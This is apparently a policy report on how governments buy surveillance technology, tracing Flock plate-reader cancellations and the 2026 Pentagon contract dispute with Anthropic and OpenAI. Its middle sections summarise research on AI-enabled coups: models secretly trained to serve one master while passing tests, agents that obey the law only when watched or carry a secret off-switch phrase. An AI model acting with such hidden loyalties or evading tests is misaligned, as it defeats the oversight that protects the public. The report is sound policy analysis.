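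A police department can share its data with agencies it approves individually, with every Flock customer in the state ("statewide lookup"), or with customers across the country ("nationwide lookup"). Flock says that cities control these settings, but a council votes on a written policy and never sees the software. If statewide lookup is on, hundreds of agencies can search the data even if the policy allows only a few neighbouring forces to do so. The contract proposed for Berkeley also let Flock make any upgrade it considered necessary to stay competitive, without the city's consent. The Berkeley board blamed that term for how lookup settings had appeared elsewhere.

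### Mountain View

The council of Mountain View, in Silicon Valley, approved a pilot of licence plate readers in 2024 and chose Flock as the supplier. The first camera went up that August and the thirtieth in January 2026. According to the Mountain View Voice (2026), other California agencies could search the data only if they accepted the city's rules, which prohibited its use for immigration enforcement.

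For three months in late 2024, agencies outside California could search the one licence plate camera then in place in Mountain View. The city says Flock turned on the nationwide setting without the police department's permission or knowledge. The federal bodies that gained access included offices of the firearms bureau, two air force bases and the Lake Mead National Recreation Area in Nevada. ABC7's *Mountain View suspends license plate readers* (2026) noted that ICE was not among them. Flock had kept no records for the period, so it could not tell whether any of these searches had returned information about a vehicle. The police chief, Mike Canfield, acknowledged that the access broke city policy and state law, which forbids sharing plate data with agencies in other states.

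Statewide lookup lasted much longer and covered 29 of the 30 cameras. More than 250 agencies that the city had not approved ran roughly 600,000 searches between December 2024 and December 2025, according to a Mountain View Voice investigation republished by San José Spotlight (2026). "We had not set it up, and we were surprised to learn of it," Canfield told the council. He also said Flock had never presented either lookup tool to his department as a feature it could configure, according to Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026). The department shares some of the blame, because nobody there reviewed the access logs for more than a year.

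The police found the setting in January 2026 and turned it off. On 2 February Canfield shut down all the cameras, and he later recommended ending the contract. Dozens of residents spoke against Flock at the meeting on 24 February, and the council voted unanimously to end the contract. Council member Chris Clark raised the possibility of letting the police keep searching Flock's database without contributing their own data. Other members rejected this, partly because it could complicate the city's attempt to recover the $154,650 it had paid.

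The council had knowingly approved licence plate cameras, unlike the Seattle members who voted for a drone without realising it. But for more than a year, a software setting allowed 250 outside agencies to use them without the council's approval.

The cameras, which the city leased, at first stayed up after the vote. The police had to rely on Flock's assurance that they were no longer collecting data, and considered taking them down themselves. Residents had reason to worry, because in Eugene, Oregon, Flock reactivated a camera after the police had ordered it off, and the police found out from a member of the public. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service* (Hughes, 2026) reports that other departments have unplugged or removed cameras themselves because Flock ignored their requests to do it.

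### Illinois and Pflugerville

An August 2025 audit by the Illinois Secretary of State concluded that Flock had broken state law by giving the border agency CBP access to Illinois plate data through the nationwide lookup, according to the Berkeley board's letter. CBP needed no contract with any Illinois city to get this access, so a city council reviewing its own purchases would have had no reason to notice it. Oak Park ended its Flock contract in August, and Evanston did the same in September.

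Sam Aly, a resident of Pflugerville, Texas, used the state's public information law to obtain figures on searches of the city's licence plate cameras. In the six months to 15 August 2026, local police searched the cameras 5,078 times, while 459 outside agencies searched them 1,597,918 times, or about 315 times for every local search. The city manager had staff cover the lenses, and on 25 August the council voted unanimously to end the contract (Petrovich, 2026, *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*).

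Most of those 1.6 million searches probably had nothing to do with Pflugerville. An officer who searches the whole network searches every participating city at once, so even a small town can record a very large number of searches. The figure is better evidence of who could see the data than of how closely anyone watched local drivers. City officials had told residents that nationwide sharing was off. That may have been true, since a city can turn off the nationwide lookup and still share with hundreds of agencies in its own state, but residents were unlikely to have understood the statement that way.

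### The case for the cameras

Police value these systems, and some results are impressive. The cameras were credited with helping to locate the body of the Brown University shooting suspect at a storage facility in New Hampshire in December 2025. Shared networks are useful for searches like this one, which crossed a state line. Canfield recommended ending Mountain View's contract even though he said the system had helped in 87 commercial burglary cases and 65 car burglary cases. The city had paid about $1,000 per case, or less counting the other investigations in which the cameras produced leads.

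Police in Santa Cruz, California, said Flock's licence plate readers had helped them make 26 arrests between June 2024 and September 2025, according to Santa Cruz Local (2026). The head of the officers' association argued that losing an effective, well-regulated tool makes it harder for officers to do their jobs.

These figures count cases in which the cameras helped, including some that would have been solved without them. In South Tucson, Arizona, one resident credited the cameras with the arrest of a homicide suspect, while another speaker credited a neighbour who had supplied a description, according to Tucson Spotlight's *South Tucson ends Flock camera contract* (2026). Settling such disputes would require a comparison with similar places that had no cameras, and none of these police departments offered one. Salida, Colorado, cancelled its contract because of a lack of results.

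A Los Angeles inspector general reported in an audit that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months whose vehicles Flock's cameras had wrongly flagged as stolen, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026).

Wide access does not always lead to abuse. The police department in Palo Alto, next to Mountain View, reviewed searches that out-of-state and federal agencies had made through the nationwide lookup (PAPD, 2026). It found none that appeared improper and none by ICE or CBP. Flock also told the department it was willing to let a third party verify that it had fixed the problem.

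Flock's founders told staff in December 2026 that they hear thanks from a crime victim every day. The company promised a new product within weeks to protect its plate readers against misuse, but did not explain how it would work, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). Such a product might catch an officer who looks up a former partner, but it would not necessarily help a city that objects to hundreds of agencies having had access at all.

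By then some councils no longer wanted a technical fix. In Santa Cruz, one member proposed keeping Flock but sharing data only with neighbouring counties that had similar policies. Nobody seconded the motion, and the council voted 6 to 1 to end the contract. Barnstable, Massachusetts, cancelled its contract after new safeguards "fell short".

### How many governments cancelled

The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm and campaign group that is suing two cities over their plate readers, publishes the most detailed list. Secure Justice, another campaign group, keeps its own count, which TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports. The counts differ mainly because they cover different periods and decisions.

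| Source | Period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Police Accountability Board | Up to March 2026 | At least 42 | Terminations and pauses |
| Secure Justice | 2021 to late August 2026 | 214 | Terminations, suspensions and non-renewals |
| Institute for Justice | January 2025 to 22 October 2026 | 284 | Cancellations and non-renewals, but not pauses or changes of supplier |

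The pace rose sharply in the summer of 2026. Secure Justice recorded 90 decisions in August alone, four times as many as in July, and the Institute for Justice has 30 entries for the first three weeks of October. The institute's total is slightly too high because it lists Newport, Kentucky, twice. It also includes places where the cameras may still be running, such as Richmond, Virginia, whose contract lasts until July 2027. San Diego's vote in November came too late for any of these counts. *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026) reports that the vote also covered the city's camera-equipped streetlights.

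Flock said in August that more than 5,000 communities used its products. The 284 cancellations equal less than 6% of that number, so most customers have stayed. The company also said that new city customers had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026. It did not say how many new customers it had, and "non-renewals" may leave out contracts that cities ended early. But Flock grew more slowly than it expected, and on 2 December it cut 391 jobs, about 28% of its staff.

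Departures from a plate reader network could become more damaging as they accumulate. Richmond's mayor said one reason for not renewing the contract was that the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it.

Nobody seems to have counted how many cities bought a replacement for Flock. Denver chose Axon, as described earlier. South Tucson's council heard about systems from Motorola, Axon and two other companies right after voting to leave Flock, but did not choose one that night. Santa Cruz left open the possibility of a replacement, and several council members said they still supported plate readers. Other cities turned against the technology itself. Englewood, Colorado, rejected Axon cameras when it dropped Flock's, and Sedona, Arizona, and Bolivar, Missouri, banned plate readers.

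A few cities also changed how they approve plate readers. El Paso's council shut down 150 cameras and barred officials from deploying any more without its approval. The civilian commission that oversees the Los Angeles police now requires public input and its own vote before any new plate reader contract. These rules are roughly what a surveillance ordinance requires for all surveillance technologies, but they apply only to plate readers.

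### What made cancellation possible

Access logs gave opponents facts that officials could not easily dispute. Woodburn, Oregon, ended its contract after an audit revealed access by ICE, and Chandler, Arizona, did so after an audit found misuse. But reviewing the logs takes work. The sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85, some of which turned out to be part of genuine investigations. The Berkeley board wanted its city's police to check their logs at least monthly. The Institute for Justice objects that such checks can only catch misuse "after the fact, when the damage has already been done", and wants a warrant requirement instead. The objection is fair, but without the logs Mountain View could not have known how many agencies were searching its data.

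Public records laws let people outside government see the same facts. They mattered most in Pflugerville, where the records contradicted the impression officials had given.

State governments could act against many contracts at once. Florida's transport department barred plate readers from state highways on 31 August 2026, and several sheriffs then gave up all their Flock cameras. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras just before the Texas Tribune reported that one agency had secretly spent $30 million from a car insurance tax on them. Plano then switched off its cameras, and Hewitt ended its contract because it had lost state funding. Grants had brought surveillance equipment to Seattle and Oakland, and the loss of outside money led to its removal about as easily in Texas.

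A city's contract determined how fast it could leave. Midland, Texas, could leave with 60 days' notice. Under the terms proposed for Berkeley, Flock would have had 30 days to correct a serious breach before the city could leave. Flock could have left if a scandal involving the city threatened the company's reputation. The company's liability would normally not have exceeded a year's fees, about $65,000 to $80,000 for each programme, even if a wrong setting exposed residents' data to federal agencies.

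Large cities have tried to improve these terms. Boston's police sought changes to a default clause that gives Flock a "worldwide, perpetual, royalty-free" licence, according to Fortune (2026). The Los Angeles police announced in July that they would not renew their contract because of a dispute over who owned the data, but they were still negotiating in September.

Public attention gave officials a reason to use these powers. Opposition crossed party lines. Gioino (2026) reported in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* that a left-leaning and a right-leaning city in Arizona had cancelled their contracts on the same day. In Oshkosh, Wisconsin, the council approved a contract and unanimously reversed its decision the next day. Theft added to the pressure, and the sheriff of St. Louis County, Minnesota, decided not to renew after thieves took half the cameras.

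In many places, police chiefs, sheriffs and mayors cancelled contracts without a council vote, often after residents complained. Voters usually elect sheriffs and mayors directly, so their decisions can still be democratic. But officials who can cancel a contract without a vote can often sign a new one the same way once the public has lost interest.

### What a federal or classified contract would lack

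Most of these conditions would be weaker if the buyer were a federal agency, and several would disappear if the work were classified. Only people with the right clearance could read a classified system's logs. A resident could request records under the federal Freedom of Information Act, but the agency could withhold properly classified material and some of the supplier's commercial information. State limits on data sharing can stop a city from handing over its records, but they do not let a state control what a federal agency buys.

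It would also be harder to attract public attention to software running on a classified network, because people can't see it and its contract isn't on the agenda of any local meeting. When a camera goes up on their street, people can photograph it and complain about it at the next council meeting.

The federal government can usually terminate a contract for convenience, which Berkeley could not do, but the agency holds that right. In Mountain View, the police chief lost confidence in the supplier and publicly explained why, and elected members voted three weeks later. A federal official who lost confidence in the supplier of a classified system could also end the contract, but if the official was content with the system, the agency could keep it without the public ever learning that there was a choice.

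## Arguments about frontier AI in government hands, 2023 to 2026

A council that votes for licence plate readers knows roughly what it is approving. That is harder to know with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, because the same model can draft a letter about a parking permit, write software, translate an intercepted message or search a million location records for patterns.

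### What a general-purpose model changes

An official can put a general-purpose model to a new use by typing a different instruction. Older tools usually needed a new purchase or at least a new feature, either of which could prompt a review. The Canadian and American rules attach safeguards to particular uses, so the safeguards don't take effect for a new use until somebody reports it.

The contract may not limit the uses either. In 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a clause for civilian AI contracts that would license the government to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose". The clause doesn't define that phrase, according to Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI*. A contract with this clause could therefore permit uses that neither side had considered.

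The range of lawful uses also grows as models improve. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, an article prompted by the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over contract limits, Rozenshtein (2026) points out that surveillance law dates from long before AI could monitor millions of people at once. Legislators had little reason to forbid monitoring on that scale when no agency had enough staff to do it.

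Updates made after a contract is signed make this harder to control. When a vendor adds a ranking feature to complaint software, an inspector may see a new list on the screen. A better version of a general-purpose model may look the same as the old one but succeed at tasks the old one failed. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis on city governments, proposes contract clauses on updates, expiry dates and "re-commissioning", or approving a system again. Repeating the full approval for every update would be impractical with models that change several times a year, so a city could repeat it only when tests show that the model can do something new and sensitive, such as identifying people from anonymous records.

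Legal scholars worry most that AI could reduce the number of people a government needs. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, whose proposal appears below, imagine AI investigators that apply for a search warrant, collect the evidence and pass it to AI prosecutors, with human lawyers approving the paperwork at the end. Today each of those steps involves officials who could refuse an unlawful order or report it.

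Suppose, for illustration, that each official involved in an illegal scheme has a 2% chance of refusing or reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 98% if the scheme needs 200 officials (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), but about 10% if it needs five.

Real officials aren't independent of one another, because they share managers, habits and fears. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for years despite a warning from government lawyers. Human refusal is therefore a poor safeguard against wrongs that look like ordinary administration, though it is probably much better against orders that anyone would recognise as criminal.

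### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar took this reasoning to its extreme in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers and officials. The report describes three ways advanced AI could remove that need.

- A head of government or a military commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
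- Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them. The model would pass the government's tests and act for its hidden master once it was running military equipment.
- A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable models to themselves, and use them for strategy, cyberattacks, persuasion and weapons design that nobody else could match.

The argument depends on three assumptions: AI will outperform human experts in these fields, developers will be able to make it reliably obey whoever controls it, and governments will hand over enough of their work to it, including the use of force. The last route also depends on very few organisations having the best models.

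The assumption about force seems weakest in the near term, because armies and police forces still consist mostly of people. But a sitting leader who wants to ignore a court or rig an election needs less force than a rebel general, and may mainly need a compliant bureaucracy. Bureaucrats do much of their work on computers, where AI can replace people soonest.

The report recommends that AI companies write rules against assisting a coup into their specifications for model behavior and their government contracts. Under its recommendations, governments would require these protections when they buy AI and forbid its use for partisan ends. They would also buy military AI from several independent suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Outside experts would audit models for hidden loyalties, and legislatures would have their own technical staff.

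Using several suppliers would limit the damage from one corrupted model, but it wouldn't stop a leader who commands all the models. The limit on any one person's control is meant to deal with that. It would be weak in a contract, because the leader it restrains would be in charge of the agency that signed, so a statute would be a better place for it.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that AI could weaken checks and balances in the short term, because legislatures often lack access and expertise and fewer officials will be able to delay an unlawful order. This danger exists even if no one attempts a coup.

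### Agents that refuse illegal orders

If AI takes over officials' work, it could be designed to refuse illegal orders as a good official would. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents, meaning systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. A law-following agent carries out its user's instructions but refuses to break the law in doing so. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for its boss.

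Their example of a prison shows what existing law would not cover. A warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop the man's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably cover the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner can't sue the system, because it isn't a legal person. He can't successfully sue the medical staff, because the system deceived them. In a state with strong legal immunity, he can't sue the government either.

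The example depends on that immunity, which varies between states. But there is wide support for the general point that lawsuits deter government agents less than private ones. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few of the about 40 scholars at a 2025 workshop in Cambridge disputed that liability would deter government AI less than it deters human officials.

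The proposal for law-following AI would give AI agents legal duties but not necessarily any rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies a precedent for this in Spanish law. The duties would prioritize the core of constitutional and criminal law rather than cover every law. The case for them is strongest for agents that carry out surveillance, prosecution, policing or imprisonment.

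Procurement is a natural place to require that AI agents follow the law, because agencies need money from Congress to buy and run the agents. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress make this money conditional on agencies proving, with a specified test before deployment, that the agents follow the law. Unlike a promise from one vendor, the condition would still apply if the agency changed supplier.

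Federal buyers already set some conditions on how models behave, through the "unbiased AI" rules. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls them the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because the government is the world's largest purchaser and can influence how companies design their products. But the rules exempt the Pentagon's national security systems. A requirement that AI follow the law, with the same exemption, would not cover some of the uses that matter most to its supporters.

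The proposal would have helped with only some of the surveillance purchases of the past 25 years, because law-following AI can enforce only the limits that a legislature has set. An agent handling requests for Mountain View's plate data might have refused searches from other states, because California law forbids that sharing. A similar agent in Seattle would have had no reason to object to the city's drone, which the police bought lawfully.

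### Who decides what the law says

A law-following agent that relies on its own reading of the law may reach eccentric conclusions and act on them in thousands of cases. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, without assuming it could corrupt the ruling by, for example, bribing a judge. But many rules that bind the executive branch are never litigated.

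An immigration agency might ask an AI agent to trace somebody's phone using location records bought from a data broker. Whether that requires a warrant is still unsettled. The AI agent may carry out an illegal search if it complies, but by refusing it would decide a disputed constitutional question against the government.

The president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If AI agents must accept these opinions, a president could obtain a favourable one before giving an unlawful order, but letting agents reject them would allow software to overrule an elected president on the meaning of the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that Congress may require law-following agents, but they want a stronger case because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims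 of executive power.

Giving judges the last word also concentrates power, since a single district judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every government agent in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges chosen at random nationwide.

Participants at the Cambridge workshop raised further objections. Designers would have to choose a method of interpretation, such as following a law's literal text or its purpose. Strict automatic obedience could also enforce rules more rigorously than legislators ever expected. In war, an overcautious weapon might fail to attack a lawful target and endanger the soldiers relying on it. Some participants worried that placing duties on AI agents would draw attention away from the companies that build them.

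These objections are strongest where the law is unclear, and much weaker when the order is to kill a political rival or forge a medical note. In uncertain cases, an agent could stop, record the request and refer it to a human lawyer, preferably one outside the office that gave the order. This would take time, as consulting a lawyer already does.

Testing may be a harder problem than interpretation. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that an agent might obey the law only while someone is watching, or that a secret phrase might switch off its limits. Houston's school district lacked access to its vendor's method, but even a buyer with full access to a frontier model's software might not be able to predict how the model will behave in untested situations.

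### The case for using AI sooner

Slow adoption has dangers too. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the federal government was falling behind the private sector, and that a wider gap would leave it unable to respond to the most serious threats from AI. She thinks this could also damage the legitimacy of democratic institutions, because oversight must keep up with the technological power of other groups. For example, a regulator that can't use advanced AI may be unable to inspect a company that uses it.

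O'Keefe and colleagues call the loss of state capacity perhaps the most significant objection to their own proposal. They expect governments to need trusted AI systems to monitor untrusted ones, and foreign rivals may not wait for safety tests. Federal adoption of AI is growing, but Brookings found that a few large agencies account for most of it.

This is a good argument against reviews as slow as San Diego's, but a much weaker one for secret contracts or unlimited uses, because governments can publish the terms of a purchase without delaying it. The argument also supports buying AI for legislatures, auditors and courts as much as for the police and the military.

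Another argument is that the Constitution binds the government whatever tools it uses. The Fourth Amendment applies to a search by software as it does to a search by a detective, and in Britain Ed Bridges won his case against the police under laws that did not mention AI. However, Rozenshtein argued in the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional" (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026).

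A recent American case supports both views. The Justice Department tried to indict six Democratic members of Congress over a video about soldiers' duty to disobey illegal orders, and a grand jury refused. Tech Policy Press' *Defining Moral Reasoning as Supply Chain Risk Threatens America's AI Advantage* cites the episode as evidence that limiting AI to "any lawful" use offers little reassurance under an administration that ignores the law. But the grand jury, a constitutional safeguard, was able to stop the prosecution because the government needed the agreement of ordinary people who could say no. AI could reduce that kind of dependence elsewhere.

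Hosted models, which run on a supplier's or agency's servers, could also make abuse easier to detect. They can log every instruction and answer with the time and the user's name, whereas an official who asks a colleague in person to audit a political opponent leaves no such record. Flock's access logs are evidence that this kind of logging helps detect abuse.

Whether logs can reveal misuse of government AI depends on who keeps them and who can read them. Forethought says that government contracts often require zero data retention, under which the supplier does not store what the customer enters or receives. That protects secrets but prevents the supplier from checking for misuse. The agency may keep its own logs, but then it controls the evidence if it is suspected of misuse. Logs can also lack the reason for a decision. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn that tax agents could single out a president's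 opponents for audits without leaving any record of a conscious choice to target them.

### What the surveillance record predicts

Earlier surveillance purchases suggest four expectations for frontier AI contracts, each of which could turn out to be wrong.

| Expectation | Earlier evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts will permit a broad range of uses | Tacoma bought a phone tracker to find explosives and used it for ordinary crime | Contracts that list the permitted uses and require fresh approval for others |
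| Models will enter through pilots, gifts or very low prices | Clearview's free trials; Palantir's gift to New Orleans | Most agencies hold a full competition or get a specific vote before first use |
| Elected members will learn important terms after deployment | Seattle's drone; San Diego's face recognition | Legislators receive the terms in time to change them |
| Restraint will be stronger where contracts and records are public | Hundreds of cancelled Flock contracts; few limits on federal data purchases | Outsiders narrow or end classified uses as often as public ones |

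The evidence for late disclosure is the least reliable because it comes largely from scandals, and councils that read the contract first don't become the subject of exposés. Frontier AI may also follow a different pattern because its suppliers are few, famous and closely watched by the press. Some publish acceptable-use policies, which list what customers may not do, so a disagreement with the government is more likely to become public than a stingray maker's secrecy agreement was.

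Flock's contracts differed from federal data purchases in more than publicity. Its customers were mostly local governments, and residents could see the cameras. A fairer test of the expectation about public contracts would compare a federal agency's open contracts with its classified ones, because the buyer and often the model would be the same.

All of these expectations were formed with some knowledge of relevant events. Discounted access for civilian agencies had begun in 2025, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was public by February 2026. The expectation about early disclosure to legislators is the easiest to check because it requires only the dates when an agency began using a model and when Congress received the terms.

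## The Pentagon's frontier AI contracts, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's was a two-year Other Transaction agreement for prototypes, according to Tillipman, so the FAR's default clauses did not apply to it.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary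 Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

### From negotiation to blacklisting

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, spent three months exchanging draft contract language.

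In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers, requiring "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this covers refusals built into a model as well as contract terms. Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably behave as people intend. He set this policy without a vote in Congress.

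At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to reconcile labelling the company a danger to national security with forcing it to supply a product because that product is essential.

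Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said a few uses of AI could undermine democratic values or were beyond what the technology could reliably do. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

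Anthropic received the formal notices on 4 March. That morning Michael, who had just called the company hostile in his memo, sent Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth's ban on contractors had no legal basis. In court, they also described the designation as much narrower than his announcement had suggested, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even to write software for a national security system unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. But after the announcement, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract.

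### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own deal with the Pentagon. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called it "rushed". OpenAI disclosed some of the wording but not the full agreement, and did not say whether it had signed an OT, a FAR contract or an agreement with another contractor.

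The disclosed wording lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for any lawful purpose. Its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons refer to existing laws and Pentagon policies. These terms caused a backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. On 2 March, Altman announced amendments on social media. The new wording bars the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

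Tillipman doubts that the surveillance clause adds much to existing law. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could reinforce the ban, or it could limit the ban to what the law already forbids. She thinks the second reading is probably right, because the rest of the disclosed wording also defines its limits by existing law. The Pentagon interprets those laws whenever it uses the system, so in practice it would then decide what the clause prohibits.

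OpenAI says the agreement refers to the laws "as they exist today", which is meant to stop later legal changes from loosening the limits. That wording helps little where current law is unclear, such as on whether the government may buy Americans' location records without a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, has taken the view that it may buy them without one.

The word "intentionally" leaves another gap. Suppose an officer asks the model to trace a foreign suspect through purchased location records, and the answer also names forty Americans who were often nearby. The officer was looking for a foreigner, so the Pentagon could argue that it had not intentionally used the system to monitor Americans. Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to cover such foreseeable results, or adding special controls on how staff handle them.

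The exclusion of the intelligence agencies is probably a stronger limit, because it is much easier to establish which agency has an account than what an officer intended. However, OpenAI and the Pentagon could end the exclusion by signing another agreement, and the disclosed terms do not require them to tell the public.

### What technical safeguards add

OpenAI defends the deal mainly by pointing to its "safety stack", a set of technical controls. The company says that its models run only in the cloud, that it controls access to them, that programs called classifiers check for forbidden uses, and that staff with security clearances are involved in the work. Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement, because it can stop a forbidden use before it happens, while a contract clause can usually only give OpenAI grounds to complain afterwards.

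A classifier can't replace legal oversight. It may recognise a request to track somebody's movements, but it probably can't tell whether a judge has issued a warrant. It is also unclear what happens if the safety stack blocks something lawful. OpenAI could cite its right to run the controls, while the Pentagon could cite "any lawful use". Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would expect the block to be removed. Altman told employees he hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would persuade the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

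If OpenAI's description is accurate, the company has more technical power to interrupt the Pentagon's work than Anthropic had, since Anthropic could not reach a Claude model once installed on a Pentagon system. Technical control alone therefore doesn't explain why the Pentagon accepted one company and blacklisted the other. A clearer difference is that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's authority over how to use the product, as Altman indicated when he told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

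### Why the type of agreement matters

If a developer learns that a Pentagon office is using its model for surveillance and believes their agreement forbids this, the developer's options depend on how it sold the model.

| Route | Rules for a dispute | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| FAR contract | Contract Disputes Act | Usually keep working and seek money later |
| OT | Whatever the two sides agreed | Anything from nothing to suspending the service |
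| Another contractor's platform | The developer's commercial agreement with that contractor | Complain to the contractor; it may have no direct claim against the government |

According to the Pentagon's guide, the Contract Disputes Act does not apply to OTs. The two sides can copy the Act's procedures into their agreement or write different ones. A developer with a product the Pentagon badly wants could therefore get stronger rights from an OT than from a FAR contract, while one that signs in a hurry could get almost none. Outsiders can't tell which rights a developer has unless they can read the agreement.

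Anthropic had its own OT, but Claude also reached classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military platform. In March 2026 the Washington Post reported that Claude was proposing targets through Maven for the American campaign in Iran. Anthropic's rights over that use may have depended on its agreement with Palantir rather than on the July OT.

A developer can also threaten to withdraw its model, but by then the use it objects to has already happened. Withdrawal may also not be possible. According to the same newspaper, commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was available. Lock-in ordinarily makes it hard for a buyer to give up software, but here it could also prevent the supplier from withdrawing it.

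### The ruling for Anthropic in California

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges under each law go to a different court, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. Anthropic filed a case in each court on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 (2011) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The Pentagon's national security systems | Purchasing across the federal government |
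| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, the official who was negotiating with the company. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and further when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids.

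The government's conduct also made Lin doubt that it feared sabotage. Michael had kept negotiating with Anthropic after he declared it an unacceptable threat. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

Section 3252 is about adversaries who might "sabotage" a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this meant covert attacks and did not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. But undisputed evidence showed that an installed model does not change and that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every version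 and decides when to install it.

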